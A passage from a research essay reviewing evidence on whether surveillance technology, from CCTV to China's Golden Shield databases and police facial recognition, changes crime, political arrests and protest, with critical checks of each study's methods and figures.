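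Even if preventive repression increases, other kinds may decrease. Governments tend to commit their worst violence against people who have already mobilised, so a government that prevents protests has fewer occasions to shoot protesters. Surveillance would then be a complement to preventive repression and a substitute for reactive violence. Dragu and Lupu suggest that this may partly explain why killings and torture have declined worldwide, but their model does not include decisions about violence, so it does not prove this explanation. Their later article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, contrasts Egypt under Hosni Mubarak, whose government used digital surveillance poorly and fell in 2011, with Egypt under Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, where extensive surveillance has coincided with a decade without a comparable protest movement. This comparison is only suggestive,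 since much else changed in Egypt over those years.

The paper's definition of preventive repression also includes surveillance and censorship, so the predicted increase in r could consist largely of more cameras and deleted posts, with no increase in arrests. The model also assumes that police never arrest the wrong person or turn a bystander into an enemy, which leaves out the main reason for expecting precision to reduce repression.

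The model also makes a more important assumption, that technology lowers the cost of effort without making it more effective. Suppose instead that costs stay at r²/2 and m²/2, while technology multiplies the effect of each unit of preventive effort by a, so that S(r) = ar. The government's effort is then a/(1 + a²). If a doubles from 1 to 2, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while the chance of stopping the opposition rises from 50 to 80 percent. The government prevents more with less repression, much as in the example city with a fixed set of targets. Dragu and Lupu therefore give a strong reason to expect that governments will stop more opposition groups early, but a weaker reason to expect that they will arrest more people to do it.

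### The security agency's own interests

Rulers depend on security agencies to carry out surveillance and arrests, and the officers' own interests can limit how much preventive repression a ruler gets. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Dragu and Przeworski model a ruler who decides how much of the regime's resources to give an agency for prevention, and what share of the remaining wealth to pay it as a reward. The agency can divert some of its prevention budget to politics, gaining influence it can use to claim a larger share of the ruler's wealth, or to corruption, which enriches its officers without reducing the ruler's share.

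The possibility of corruption leaves the ruler worse off. According to the solutions in Dragu and Przeworski's appendix, a ruler who has to worry only about politics spends a third of the regime's resources on prevention and has a one-in-three chance of survival. If the agency can also pocket diverted money at its full value, both figures fall to a quarter. A bigger budget gives the officers more to steal, so the ruler keeps the budget small enough, and their reward high enough, that stealing does not pay. The agency then diverts nothing, but the ruler gets less prevention.

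The model contains no surveillance technology, but it implies another way technology could increase repression. By the same formulas, a ruler whose agency always obeyed without reward would put half of the regime's resources into prevention. Software that replaced officers or exposed their corruption would move the ruler closer to that position, even if it didn't help identify opponents. Technology could also have the opposite effect, because large equipment contracts give officials new opportunities to steal. The model also omits an agency's incentive to exaggerate threats in order to protect its budget. Such an agency might welcome software that produces long lists of suspects, regardless of the lists' precision.

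Corruption also makes security budgets harder to interpret. Using another model, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024, *Strength in Numbers?*) show that when corruption in the security services increases, spending can rise while repressive capacity falls. A local government that spends more on its police after acquiring a surveillance system may therefore be repressing more people or getting less for its money.

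## What CCTV studies show about deterrence

The theories discussed so far treat surveillance mainly as a way for police to find people. A visible camera may also deter people from acting at all, and if a government's opponents stay at home, it has few people to arrest. Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from studies of closed-circuit television (CCTV) and ordinary crime, such as theft and assault.

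### How a camera could change behaviour

A thief who notices a camera may decide that the risk of arrest is too high. Deterrence depends only on what the thief believes, so even a broken camera works until thieves learn it is broken. Responding to a robbery in progress is harder, because an operator has to notice it on the right screen and get a patrol there in time. The *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) describes an evaluation of 13 English camera schemes, whose control rooms often had no direct line to the police. Without one, operators who saw a crime could only dial 999, and their calls got no priority.

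Recordings can also help the police identify offenders later and persuade them to plead guilty. Somebody has to search the footage and recognise a face, and they usually know where to look because a victim has reported the crime. AI analysis could take over both the watching and the searching. It would strengthen the deterrent effect of seeing a camera only if people knew about the software and expected it to catch them.

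Thieves may also move to streets without cameras, which researchers call displacement. Suppose two similar streets each have 100 thefts a year, one gets cameras, and ten thefts move to the other. Comparing 90 thefts with 110 suggests that the cameras prevented 20, although they prevented none. Police records can also hide a real fall in crime, because cameras reveal offences that nobody would otherwise have reported.

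### Forty years of evaluations

The largest review, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), pools 76 evaluations, including 34 from the United Kingdom and 24 from the United States. It includes only studies that measured crime before and after installation, both in the area with cameras and in a comparison area. Crime fell by 13 percent on average. Gaffney and colleagues convert the same result differently and get 10 percent.

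The table uses the review's effect sizes, as Gaffney and colleagues report them. Each effect size can be read as the number of crimes to expect without cameras for every 100 that occur with cameras.

| Setting or crime type | Evaluations | Crimes without cameras per 100 with them | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 114 | Yes |
| Car parks | 8 | 159 | Yes |
| Drug crime | 6 | 125 | Yes |
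| Vehicle crime | 23 | 116 | Yes |
| Property crime | 22 | 116 | Yes |
| Violent crime | 29 | 105 | No |
| Disorder | 5 | 99 | No |

Cameras had no measurable effect on disorder, which is probably the category closest to unruly crowds, though five evaluations are too few to rule out an effect. Results also varied widely between evaluations, so the average poorly predicts the effect of cameras in any particular place.

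Schemes with active monitoring, where someone watches a live feed, had an effect size equivalent to 117 in the table. The figure for passive schemes, which only record, was 102, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This suggests that cameras need someone watching to be effective, but other differences between the schemes may explain part of the gap. Of the 54 active schemes, 30 were British, and none of the British schemes was known to be passive. Britain also had 12 of the 14 schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting or security guards, and those 14 had by far the largest effects of any group except car park schemes.

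A randomised trial in Newark, New Jersey, provides better evidence that monitoring the cameras matters. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) reports that violent crime and disorder fell in the camera schemes that were randomly assigned extra operators. However, the operators were part of a wider patrol strategy, so the trial cannot separate the effect of monitoring from that of the police response. Nancy La Vigne of the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, summarises an evaluation in Baltimore, Chicago and Washington that also found significant reductions in crime where trained staff routinely monitored concentrated groups of cameras.

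CCTV seems to displace crime less often than its critics might expect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* reports that only 6 of the 50 studies in the Piza review found displacement. In 15, crime also fell in nearby areas.

### Three cities and a football league

Priks (2024) explains in *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime?* that many older studies do not isolate the effect of cameras well. Authorities tend to install cameras where crime is rising, which can mask a real benefit, and often add patrols or lighting at the same time. Newer studies avoid some of these problems by using accidents in the timing of camera installation. They typically find that cameras reduce crime in urban settings by 20 to 25 percent, mainly by reducing theft.

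In Medellín, Colombia, officials chose 587 sites for new cameras in 2013 without ranking them. They had installed 448 by April 2015, in an order that depended largely on permits and logistics. Gómez and colleagues divided the surrounding area into squares of 70 by 70 metres and used difference-in-differences to compare squares near active cameras with the rest. Reported crime fell by 19 percent within 120 metres of a camera, and violent crime by 26 percent. The researchers found no clear displacement of crime, but their test was weak because a few displaced crimes spread over many neighbouring squares are hard to detect.

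The city added cameras but kept twelve operators on each shift, so the number of cameras per operator rose from 32 to 69. Arrests near the cameras did not clearly change, and the study period was too short for footage to lead to many convictions. Gómez and colleagues therefore conclude that the cameras deterred offenders who overestimated the risk of being caught or didn't want to take it. The effect also grew over time, which is surprising if offenders were gradually learning how few people watched the cameras.

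Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, put far more effort into monitoring. Its control centre had more than a hundred employees, and patrols reached a scene in about five minutes on average. *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi 2018) estimates that crime fell by about 20 percent on monitored streets. Police also patrolled the targeted areas continuously, so the estimate combines the effects of cameras and patrols. The published version (Munyo and Rossi 2020) reports no evidence that crime moved elsewhere.

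The reductions in crime in Medellín and Montevideo are almost identical, even though one city barely monitored its new cameras and the other monitored them constantly. The cities differ too much for this comparison to show whether monitoring matters, but it does show that cameras can deter crime even when people or software interpret little of the footage.

Cameras seem to deter planned offences more than impulsive ones. Stockholm installed cameras in its underground stations between 2006 and 2008, at dates that depended partly on how long each permit took. Priks (2015), in *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, finds that crime fell by about 25 percent at stations in the city centre but did not fall in the suburbs. Robbery dropped by 60 percent and pickpocketing by 20 percent, while assaults and drug offences did not change. About 15 percent of the deterred crimes moved to the area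 just outside the stations. Priks suggests that cameras may have had no effect in the suburbs because professional pickpockets work mainly in the centre or because guards are closer there, but cannot tell which explanation is right.

Perhaps the most relevant study for protest is about football crowds. Swedish stadiums installed cameras at different times in 2000 and 2001, and police searched the tapes when there was trouble. In *Do Surveillance Cameras Affect Unruly Behavior?* (2014), Priks counts how often spectators threw coins, bottles and other objects onto the pitch. Comparing each stadium before and after installation, Priks finds about 65 percent fewer incidents with cameras, and no increase in trouble outside. Referees recorded the incidents without using the cameras, so better detection cannot have distorted the count. The data include only 211 games without cameras, with roughly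 55 incidents in total, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The people throwing things were probably ordinary supporters who expected the crowd to hide them. Cameras can apparently weaken that protection even when police identify people only afterwards.

### Does facial recognition reduce crime?

Much less is known about cameras with AI analysis. RAND's *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (2025) concludes that the benefits of police facial recognition have yet to be measured and weighed against its risks. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* estimates the technology's effect using the different dates at which police in 268 cities adopted it between 1997 and 2020. Homicide and other serious violence fell after adoption, and fell more in cities that adopted early. But cities that buy the technology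 may improve their policing in other ways at the same time, which could explain some of the decline. A lower homicide rate also doesn't show whether people feared being identified or the police caught more offenders.

Evidence conflicts on whether surveillance increases racial disparities in arrests. The 268-city study found no increase in these disparities in arrests for violence. Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 American cities in a single year and found that facial recognition was associated with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. In a student thesis on Chicago, Gao linked surveillance to fewer vehicle thefts but found no link with homicide or robbery, though a before-and-after correlation in one city is weak evidence either way.

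Police often use facial recognition software to find particular people, whether or not it deters anyone. London's Metropolitan Police made 1,135 arrests with its help in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Cameras on vans compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted offenders and people under court orders. The police commissioner gives the technology some credit for a fall in murders, but offers no comparison that would test this. The arrests are easier to attribute to the software. It can identify people on the list even when they are only walking to the shops, and it would work the same way with a list of activists.

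Finding more offenders does not necessarily reduce crime. Automatic number-plate readers identify cars instead of faces. In an Arizona experiment, readers mounted on patrol cars led to more arrests and more recoveries of stolen vehicles, but thefts did not fall. Researchers writing in the American magazine City Journal associate newer, fixed readers with 11 percent fewer vehicle thefts.

### Cameras and feeling safe in China

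Cameras might also help a government by making residents feel safer. Xu counts social stability among the public goods that keep moderates from protesting, so cameras could in principle serve co-optation as well as repression. In *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) matched 22,572 police contracts for surveillance equipment in Chinese cities with surveys of 11,411 urban residents in 2016 and 2018. Residents of cities that had spent more per person on cameras rated their community as safer on a four-point scale.

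The effect is tiny, however. Liang and colleagues estimate a coefficient of 0.020 on the natural logarithm of spending, so a 10 percent increase in spending raises perceived safety by 0.020 × ln(1.1), or about 0.002 points. Doubling the spending would add only about 0.014 points. They state that a 10 percent increase adds 0.2 points, which is 100 times what their coefficient implies.

Liang and colleagues found this effect among local residents but not among migrants in general, and it was negligible in cities where people had little trust in the local authorities. Cameras therefore seem to reassure mainly people who already trust the government. Whether the cameras cause the effect is also uncertain. Police may buy cameras where people feel unsafe, so Liang and colleagues used past protests to predict spending. This works only if protests affect residents' feelings of safety through cameras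 alone, but a city with a history of unrest may also have more police on the streets or more anxious residents.

### From theft to protest

A 13 or 20 percent reduction in crime does not imply a similar reduction in protest. Thieves want to go unnoticed and can often steal somewhere else, whereas protesters usually want the public to see them. A march on a ministry loses much of its purpose if it moves to an unwatched side street. Dissent may therefore be less likely than theft to move elsewhere, but more likely to change form, for example into private meetings or anonymous leaflets. A study that counts crimes on neighbouring streets would not detect that change.

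A protester's risk of arrest also depends on how many others march, whereas a thief who gives up has little effect on the risk to other thieves. Suppose 1,000 people plan to march and the police can arrest 50 of them, so each faces a 5 percent risk. If cameras scare away 130 people, the risk for the remaining 870 rises to 5.7 percent, which may scare away more. A small initial effect could therefore shrink a protest greatly, though it might not matter to a crowd of 100,000.

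Facial recognition could have a larger effect by letting police make arrests after the crowd has gone home. If they can trace 500 of the 1,000 marchers over the following month, the risk of arrest rises from 5 to 50 percent. The football study makes it plausible that people in crowds respond to the risk of later arrest. But supporters could stop throwing bottles and still watch the match, whereas people in a country that bans protest can obey only by staying away. Protesters may also care far more about their cause than supporters do about throwing things, and may face far harsher punishment.

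For many police forces, identifying a protest's organisers may matter more than deterring the crowd. A passive camera that barely affects theft looks like a failure in the CCTV studies, but its recordings could still show who met whom before a march. Software makes such recordings more useful because police can search them without a victim telling them where to look. The Chinese studies of cameras and political arrests, and of facial recognition and protest, test these uses more directly.

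If cameras affected protesters the way they affected offenders in Medellín, there would be fewer protests but no clear change in arrests, so the effect would not show up in arrest records.

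## Databases, street cameras and political arrests in Chinese counties

Police surveillance seems to have increased political arrests in China. Xu compares counties that received new surveillance systems early with counties that received them later or not at all. After receiving the systems, the early counties spent more on security and locked up more activists, while their welfare spending grew more slowly.

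### How the Golden Shield works

In 1998, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, proposed a national surveillance system called the Golden Shield Project. The system began operating in 2003, and its first phase was complete in 2005.

Each local police force has a database with every resident's photo, identity number, address and household members, linked to similar databases across the country. Another database lists people the police consider a threat to social stability. Hotels, internet cafés, stations, airports and ticket offices have terminals that scan identity cards, so police can find out when someone on the list checks in or buys a ticket. This doesn't require AI, because the system only has to look up a number on a list.

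A ticket alert for a blacklisted petitioner may cost almost nothing, but somebody still has to go to the station and detain the petitioner. Xu's only source for these alerts is an interview with a local official in Sichuan in 2015, but *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) describes a similar case. The Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province, have spent 16 years protesting against the seizure of their land, and the government receives their train and hotel bookings. They have tried to travel to Beijing 20 times in the past few years, but masked men seize them, often before they leave. According to criminal charges that the father received in 2025, police had spent about $37,000 on stopping the family's petitions. A government that acts on more alerts may therefore need a bigger police budget.

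The Golden Shield's software also searches websites, forums and social media for keywords and reports signs of unrest to the local police. Officers can identify and locate a post's author by matching an internet address with the population database. Police also use these tools against ordinary crime, but the project had an explicitly political purpose. Kang quotes a classified blueprint from its second phase that includes the aim "Consolidate Communist Party rule".

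### The street cameras

In the late 2000s the ministry began adding street cameras to the system. One of its programmes, the City Alarm and Surveillance Camera Pilot Project (known as the 3111 Initiative), reached about 660 counties and urban districts in three waves.

| Places in the wave | Counties and districts | Cameras in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cities | about 50 | 2008 |
| 22 cities | about 130 | 2010 |
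| Individual counties and districts | 470 | 2012 |

The pilots were meant to demonstrate the cameras to the rest of the country, and they were spread fairly evenly across China's 31 provinces. This helps Xu's study, because if the ministry had chosen places where it expected unrest, arrests would probably have risen there even without the cameras. Xu also finds that counties with more political arrests in the past were no more likely to become pilots.

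### What happened to security spending and arrests

Xu studies the databases and the cameras separately because the available records cover different years. The outcome for the databases is security spending in about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007, and the outcome for the cameras is the list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017.

Xu uses an award to identify which counties had finished their databases by 2005. In 2006 the ministry honoured the police of about 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, for excellent work in completing the first phase. Xu treats counties in these prefectures as having the system and counties in the other 280 as not having it yet.

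The table shows estimates from difference-in-differences and from a second method. The second method compares counties that had the same spending or arrests the year before, in case past repression influenced where surveillance arrived first.

| Outcome | Surveillance | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending | Databases | +11.6% | +3.6% |
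| Political prisoners per county per year | Cameras | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| The same, without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang | Cameras | +0.109 | +0.042 |

All six estimates are statistically significant. If either method's assumptions are correct, the true effect should lie between the two estimates, so Xu treats them as upper and lower bounds. For spending, the lower estimate measures only the increase within one year. In the same model, about three quarters of any increase carries over to the next year, so the effect would reach 0.036 + 0.754 × 0.036, or about 6.3 percent, by the second year. Xu also tries a third method, which gives more weight to comparison counties whose spending had previously followed the same path as the award-winning group's, and finds an increase of 6.9 percent.

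The average county had 0.13 recorded political prisoners a year, so an extra 0.095 is an increase of about three quarters, though Xu describes it as almost a doubling. The absolute effect is small, at about one extra prisoner per pilot county every ten years. Across all the pilots up to 2017, that comes to roughly 400 people, or less than a tenth of the recorded detentions. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.15.

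These results contradict the claim that surveillance reduces repression, at least if repression means political detention. They don't show whether police tortured or killed fewer people, or whether early arrests prevented police violence against crowds. If Xu is right that stable dictatorships rarely round people up indiscriminately, Chinese police were already making few mass arrests that better information could replace.

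### Did repression replace welfare?

Xu's theory also predicts that governments will spend less on keeping people content once they can find their opponents. After 2005, annual security spending rose by 28.8 million yuan more in counties with completed databases than in other counties. Welfare spending rose by 30.7 million yuan less and agricultural spending by 9.9 million less, while education spending did not clearly differ. Governments may have increased welfare spending more slowly than elsewhere rather than cut it.

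This supports the idea that repression substitutes for co-optation, but it is weaker evidence than the arrests. Xu's model compares counties with the same total budget, so extra money for security has to come from other categories. Xu replies that the other three categories together lost about 60 percent more than security gained, which budget pressure alone would not explain. But that figure includes the education estimate, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without education, the losses exceed security's gain by about 40 percent.

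The amounts in yuan are also hard to reconcile with the percentages. An increase of 28.8 million yuan would equal 11.6 percent only in a county that spent about 250 million a year on security, so a few large, rich counties may strongly influence these estimates.

The camera pilots provide another test, with mixed results. Pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than otherwise expected, about 5 percent less grain and about 10 percent less of the oil crops. The pilots had no measurable effect on the number of welfare centres, the beds in them or the number of pupils in schools, although welfare centres are much more relevant to the theory than grain.

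Xu uses the grain harvests to rule out a more benign explanation, that surveillance made public services more efficient. City cameras could hardly help a government support farmers more efficiently. But it is also hard to see why they would shrink the harvest, unless officials responded by neglecting farming. The pilot counties may instead have been urbanising faster and building on their fields. If so, they were already developing differently from the other counties, which would also cast some doubt on the arrest results.

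Xu also cannot rule out the possibility that Karpa and colleagues describe, in which governments save on welfare by directing benefits at particular people.

### Problems with the spending estimates

The spending data end in 2007, two years after the first phase, and much of the difference between the two groups appears in that final year. Two years are too few to tell a lasting change in spending from a temporary one, such as the cost of hiring and training officers to use a new system.

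The award is also an imperfect measure of which prefectures had the databases. Some may have finished their databases on time without winning an award, and many others presumably caught up in 2006 or 2007. Both would make the estimated effect too small. The estimate could also be too large, because police forces that win awards may be ambitious and well connected, and so able to get larger budgets with or without a database. Comparing each county with its own past corrects for this only if their advantage stayed constant.

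Some of the extra money may have paid for surveillance itself. Xu says the central government funded most of the Golden Shield, so its cost should not appear in county budgets. But ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analyses about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020, finds that local governments buy most of China's surveillance equipment. Most of these purchases came after Xu's spending data end, so they probably don't explain the whole increase. Still, even a centrally funded system needs local staff and maintenance, and a county can pay for these without repressing anyone.

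### Did the cameras cause the arrests?

Xu's list of prisoners includes only cases that human rights organisations heard about. Kang cites an estimate, based on government statistics, that China put at least 55,000 to 110,000 people under residential surveillance, a form of confinement without trial, in the past decade. Many of them were probably not political prisoners, but the list clearly covers only a small part of what Chinese police do. If activists in the pilot areas had better contacts with these organisations, and those contacts improved over time, recorded arrests would rise faster there even if actual arrests did not.

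It is also unclear how the cameras would have led to these arrests. About 82 percent of the detentions were for offences such as association, speech and spreading information, which street cameras cannot easily detect. Cameras could help police follow someone they had already identified online, or show who attended a meeting, but Xu has no information on whether police used footage in any of these cases. Pilot counties may also have received better-trained officers or more attention from the ministry along with the cameras.

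Even if the cameras caused the arrests, police might have been catching more of the committed opponents or just treating milder critics as opponents. Xu argues that they were catching committed opponents, since most of the people arrested for online activity had used the internet to mobilise others, and the results hold when internet-related arrests are excluded. This makes it unlikely that police were just locking people up for what they read online, but it doesn't show whether they had also become less tolerant of petitioners or small protests.

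Another problem is that the largest wave of cameras came into operation in 2012, and Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party that November. In 2015 police across the country detained hundreds of human rights lawyers, and according to Kang, they had identified them through the Golden Shield. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a national crackdown only if the crackdown affects pilot and other counties equally. If more lawyers and activists lived in the pilot counties, arrests would have risen faster there even without cameras.

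Xu's checks make the crackdown a less convincing explanation. Before 2012, arrests followed almost identical paths in the third-wave counties and in counties that never joined the programme. The results also hold when Xu excludes Beijing and, in a separate analysis, urban districts, where lawyers are most likely to live. But similar trends before 2012 can't show that a later campaign would have affected both groups equally.

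### Cameras that arrived in waves

Since Xu did this research, economists and political scientists have become more worried about difference-in-differences studies in which places adopt a measure at different times. The usual regression partly compares late adopters with early adopters, who are already under surveillance. That comparison is valid if the effect is the same everywhere and never changes, but *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille 2021) calls that unlikely in most applications.

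For example, suppose that cameras in a county that got them early add 0.3 prisoners in 2010 but 0.1 in 2012, because their effect is fading. Another county gets cameras in 2012, and they add 0.1 prisoners that year. The early county's prisoner count has fallen by 0.2, so using it as the comparison gives an estimate of 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3, three times the true effect. If the effect grew over time instead, the estimate would be too low.

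This is probably a minor problem for Xu. About 2,200 of the 2,860 counties never joined the pilot programme, and around 70 percent of those that did were in the last wave, so most of the comparisons are with counties outside the programme. Xu also plots the last wave against only the counties that never joined, which avoids the problem. Arrests still rise more steeply in the pilot counties.

*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the trends themselves are the greater concern. It reanalysed 49 political science studies using newer methods and usually found effects in the same direction. But most of the studies had too little data to show that their effect would hold if underlying trends differed even mildly. Xu's article does not appear to be among the 49, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication, even though the data are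 public. With an effect as small as one prisoner per county per decade, it would be very useful to know how large a difference in trends would overturn the result.

### Why the gap closed by 2017

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance, but cannot test either explanation. If police had run out of dissidents to arrest, surveillance would increase repression for a few years and then leave fewer people to repress. If people were hiding, arrests would have fallen because the opposition was more afraid, and the decline would not mean that repression had eased.

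A simpler explanation is that the other counties got cameras too. The 3111 Initiative was one of several overlapping programmes. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* describes a national video surveillance campaign that began in 2003, another that grew out of it in 2005, and a third, Sharp Eyes, that extended coverage to the countryside from 2015. According to ChinaFile, the number of procurement notices for surveillance grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, and at least 998 counties bought equipment in 2019. If the gap closed because the other counties caught up, the cameras' effect on arrests may never have faded. Xu's estimate would then be too low, because it compares counties that have many cameras with counties that have fewer.

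Incomplete records could also explain this result. News of a detention can take years to reach a human rights organisation, so the most recent years in such a database are often the least complete. Missing cases would bring the figures for both groups closer to zero and make the groups look more alike.

The effects of surveillance on behaviour may wear off. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026) uses two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. People complied more with the authorities when surveillance was new, but the effect faded as they got used to it, and reinforcing the surveillance did not sustain the effect. This is evidence against the idea that people had become more cautious by 2017. However, the study is about everyday compliance, and an activist who risks prison has much stronger reasons to stay careful.

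### Cameras and neighbourhood agents

Later research also casts doubt on the idea that cameras replace human watchers. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024) describes the neighbourhood agents whom Chinese local governments hire to visit people on the watchlist, record who moves in and out, and settle complaints. In many neighbourhoods, agents start each month with ten points, and their pay falls as they lose points. They lose one point for missing a visit to someone on the list and two to five for failing to stop a complaint from turning into collective action.

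Guo finds that cameras and agents both reduce the number of protests, but only agents make a complaint less likely to grow into unrest. The essay doesn't give the size of these effects. The difference makes sense because an agent, unlike a camera, can promise to fix a problem or threaten the person complaining. The difference also fits the increase in security spending, since surveillance that uncovers more complaints creates more work for the people who handle them.

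Cameras also help with ordinary policing. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that crime fell more steeply between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. (This is a different Xu.) A county could therefore have wanted cameras, and the staff to run them, for reasons unrelated to dissent.

Most of the technology Xu studied predates modern AI. The databases of 2005 matched identity numbers and keywords, and the last pilot cameras were running by 2012. Xu describes facial recognition as a recent addition, so it could have contributed to arrests only towards the end of the period. The increase in arrests is therefore mainly evidence about digital surveillance in which police officers watched the footage and decided whom to pursue.

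## Facial recognition and protest in Chinese cities

Most of the cameras in Xu's study could record faces but not identify them. After the camera pilots ended, Chinese police bought software that identifies faces. Two large studies link this software to less unrest, and both find that cameras without it have little effect on unrest citywide. Neither study counts arrests, so it is unclear whether people stayed at home out of fear or police detained the organisers before they could act.

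### From a picture to a name

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with the photos in a database and returns the closest matches. Without it, an officer with footage of a stranger has to find somebody who knows that person. In China, the software connected the cameras to the photos already in the Golden Shield's population database.

The software can also link recordings from different cameras. ChinaFile describes a network that officials planned in 2019 for Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in southern China. Ten cameras could photograph a visitor on the way up the local mountain, from the bus station to the statue at the top. An officer might watch all ten recordings without noticing that the same person appears in each, but software can combine them into one route. Police can do this days later, so they don't need to stop anyone at a protest to find out who was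 there.

Preventing protest was one of the official reasons for building such systems. The government warned in its documents that easier travel and communication let people from different places "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally".

Facial recognition coverage was still uneven at the end of the 2010s. Among the winning bids that ChinaFile analysed, the number mentioning the human face rose from one in 2009 to about 470 in 2019. When Chongxin county in the north-west sought nearly 400 cameras that year, it listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. Facial recognition can also use ordinary cameras if their pictures are sharp enough, but many local systems did not share data. Procurement records are therefore better evidence of what officials wanted than of what their systems could do.

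### Police buy the software after unrest

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines two sets of records. The first, a database of events extracted from news reports, contains 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter are protests, and the rest are public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to start a boycott.

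The other data set contains almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Beraja and colleagues match these to 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software and find 28,023 contracts between the firms and police or other security bodies. In one contract, a police department in the north-east ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

They then test whether a prefecture buys more after a quarter with more unrest, compared with its own average and with other prefectures at the same time. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is followed by an increase in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly one extra contract for every 27 extra incidents, given that the average prefecture has 2.4 incidents and signs 1.7 contracts a quarter. The conversion is rough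 because an average of 2.4 incidents implies about 19,800 in total, more than twice the number they report.

The timing suggests that police were reacting to unrest. Their purchases of facial recognition were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Still, something else, such as rapid growth, could increase both unrest and police budgets. Beraja and colleagues therefore isolate the part of unrest that depends on the weather. They start with 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, and allow each to have a different effect on days with unrest elsewhere in China. An algorithm then picks the combinations that best predict local unrest, the strongest of which is thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. Using only this predicted unrest, they estimate an effect on purchases of 0.35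 to 0.38, almost twice their earlier estimate.

The larger estimate, 0.377, depends partly on how the algorithm randomly splits the data, which is determined by a number called the seed. Beraja and colleagues use seed 1 for this estimate, but when they tried the first 100 seeds, the median was 0.241. The effect on purchases therefore seems real, but is probably closer to the original 0.20 than to 0.377.

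Local officials seem to buy digital surveillance more to protect against disorder of any kind than to suppress particular political demands. In counties across four provinces, as well as Beijing and Tianjin, spending on digital surveillance rose with the number of protests, and rose significantly more when protests were violent. What the protesters wanted made no significant difference, although it should have if officials were mainly trying to suppress particular demands.

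### Does the software reduce unrest?

Police buy facial recognition software where there is unrest, so places with more software will tend to have more unrest even if the software works. Beraja and colleagues therefore look at how strongly unrest responds to weather that favors protest, and whether the response is weaker where police have already bought more software. Their main estimate implies that if a quarter's weather would bring ten extra incidents to a prefecture with an average amount of software, it would bring about 7.5 to one whose police have one standard deviation more.

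The table shows this reduction for each kind of equipment, calculated from their estimates. The ranges come from different control variables.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of conducive weather | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by police | −25 to −29% | At the 5 or 10 percent level |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | −62 to −70% | At the 1 or 5 percent level |
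| Police cameras alone | +5 to +6% | No |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | About −5% | No |

Beraja and colleagues say that software and cameras together halve the effect of the weather, but their coefficients imply a larger reduction. The result for cameras alone is similar to what the CCTV reviews found for disorder. It covers only new purchases, though, and many cities already had cameras from earlier programmes.

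The last row checks the main result using facial recognition purchases by hospitals, schools and state banks. If well-run or technically advanced cities were calmer regardless of police surveillance, these purchases should also go with less unrest, but there is no clear association. However, the police estimate and this one differ by only about 1.5 to 1.7 standard errors, if the two are roughly independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

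The main estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from practically no reduction to almost half.

A more important limitation is that unrest can respond less to the weather without falling overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more police software is associated with only about 0.15 fewer incidents per quarter, and this difference disappears when Beraja and colleagues control for population. Prefectures with more of both software and cameras actually have more unrest in average weather, probably because police buy the technology where unrest is growing, which would hide some of its benefit to them. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that facial recognition dampens surges of unrest, but much weaker evidence that it lowers the total.

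### Cameras on the block and software across the city

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study presented at a conference in August 2026, locates cameras directly by using image-recognition software to find them in 8.2 million street-view pictures from 577,637 locations in China. It compares the cameras' positions with those of 136,330 protests and adds data on which cities had bought facial recognition.

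Protests were less common in the most heavily monitored spots, but this effect reached no further than 200 metres. There were signs of extra protests 200 to 400 metres away, which would mean that some crowds moved a short distance. The density of cameras had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. But cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were most common. The abstract describes this relationship as strong but gives no figure.

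The apparent movement of protests is a little surprising, since protesters usually have a particular place in mind. Perhaps protesters 300 metres away can still be seen from the same government office. The movement also means that a study of a single square could be misleading, because protests there could fall while the city's total stayed the same.

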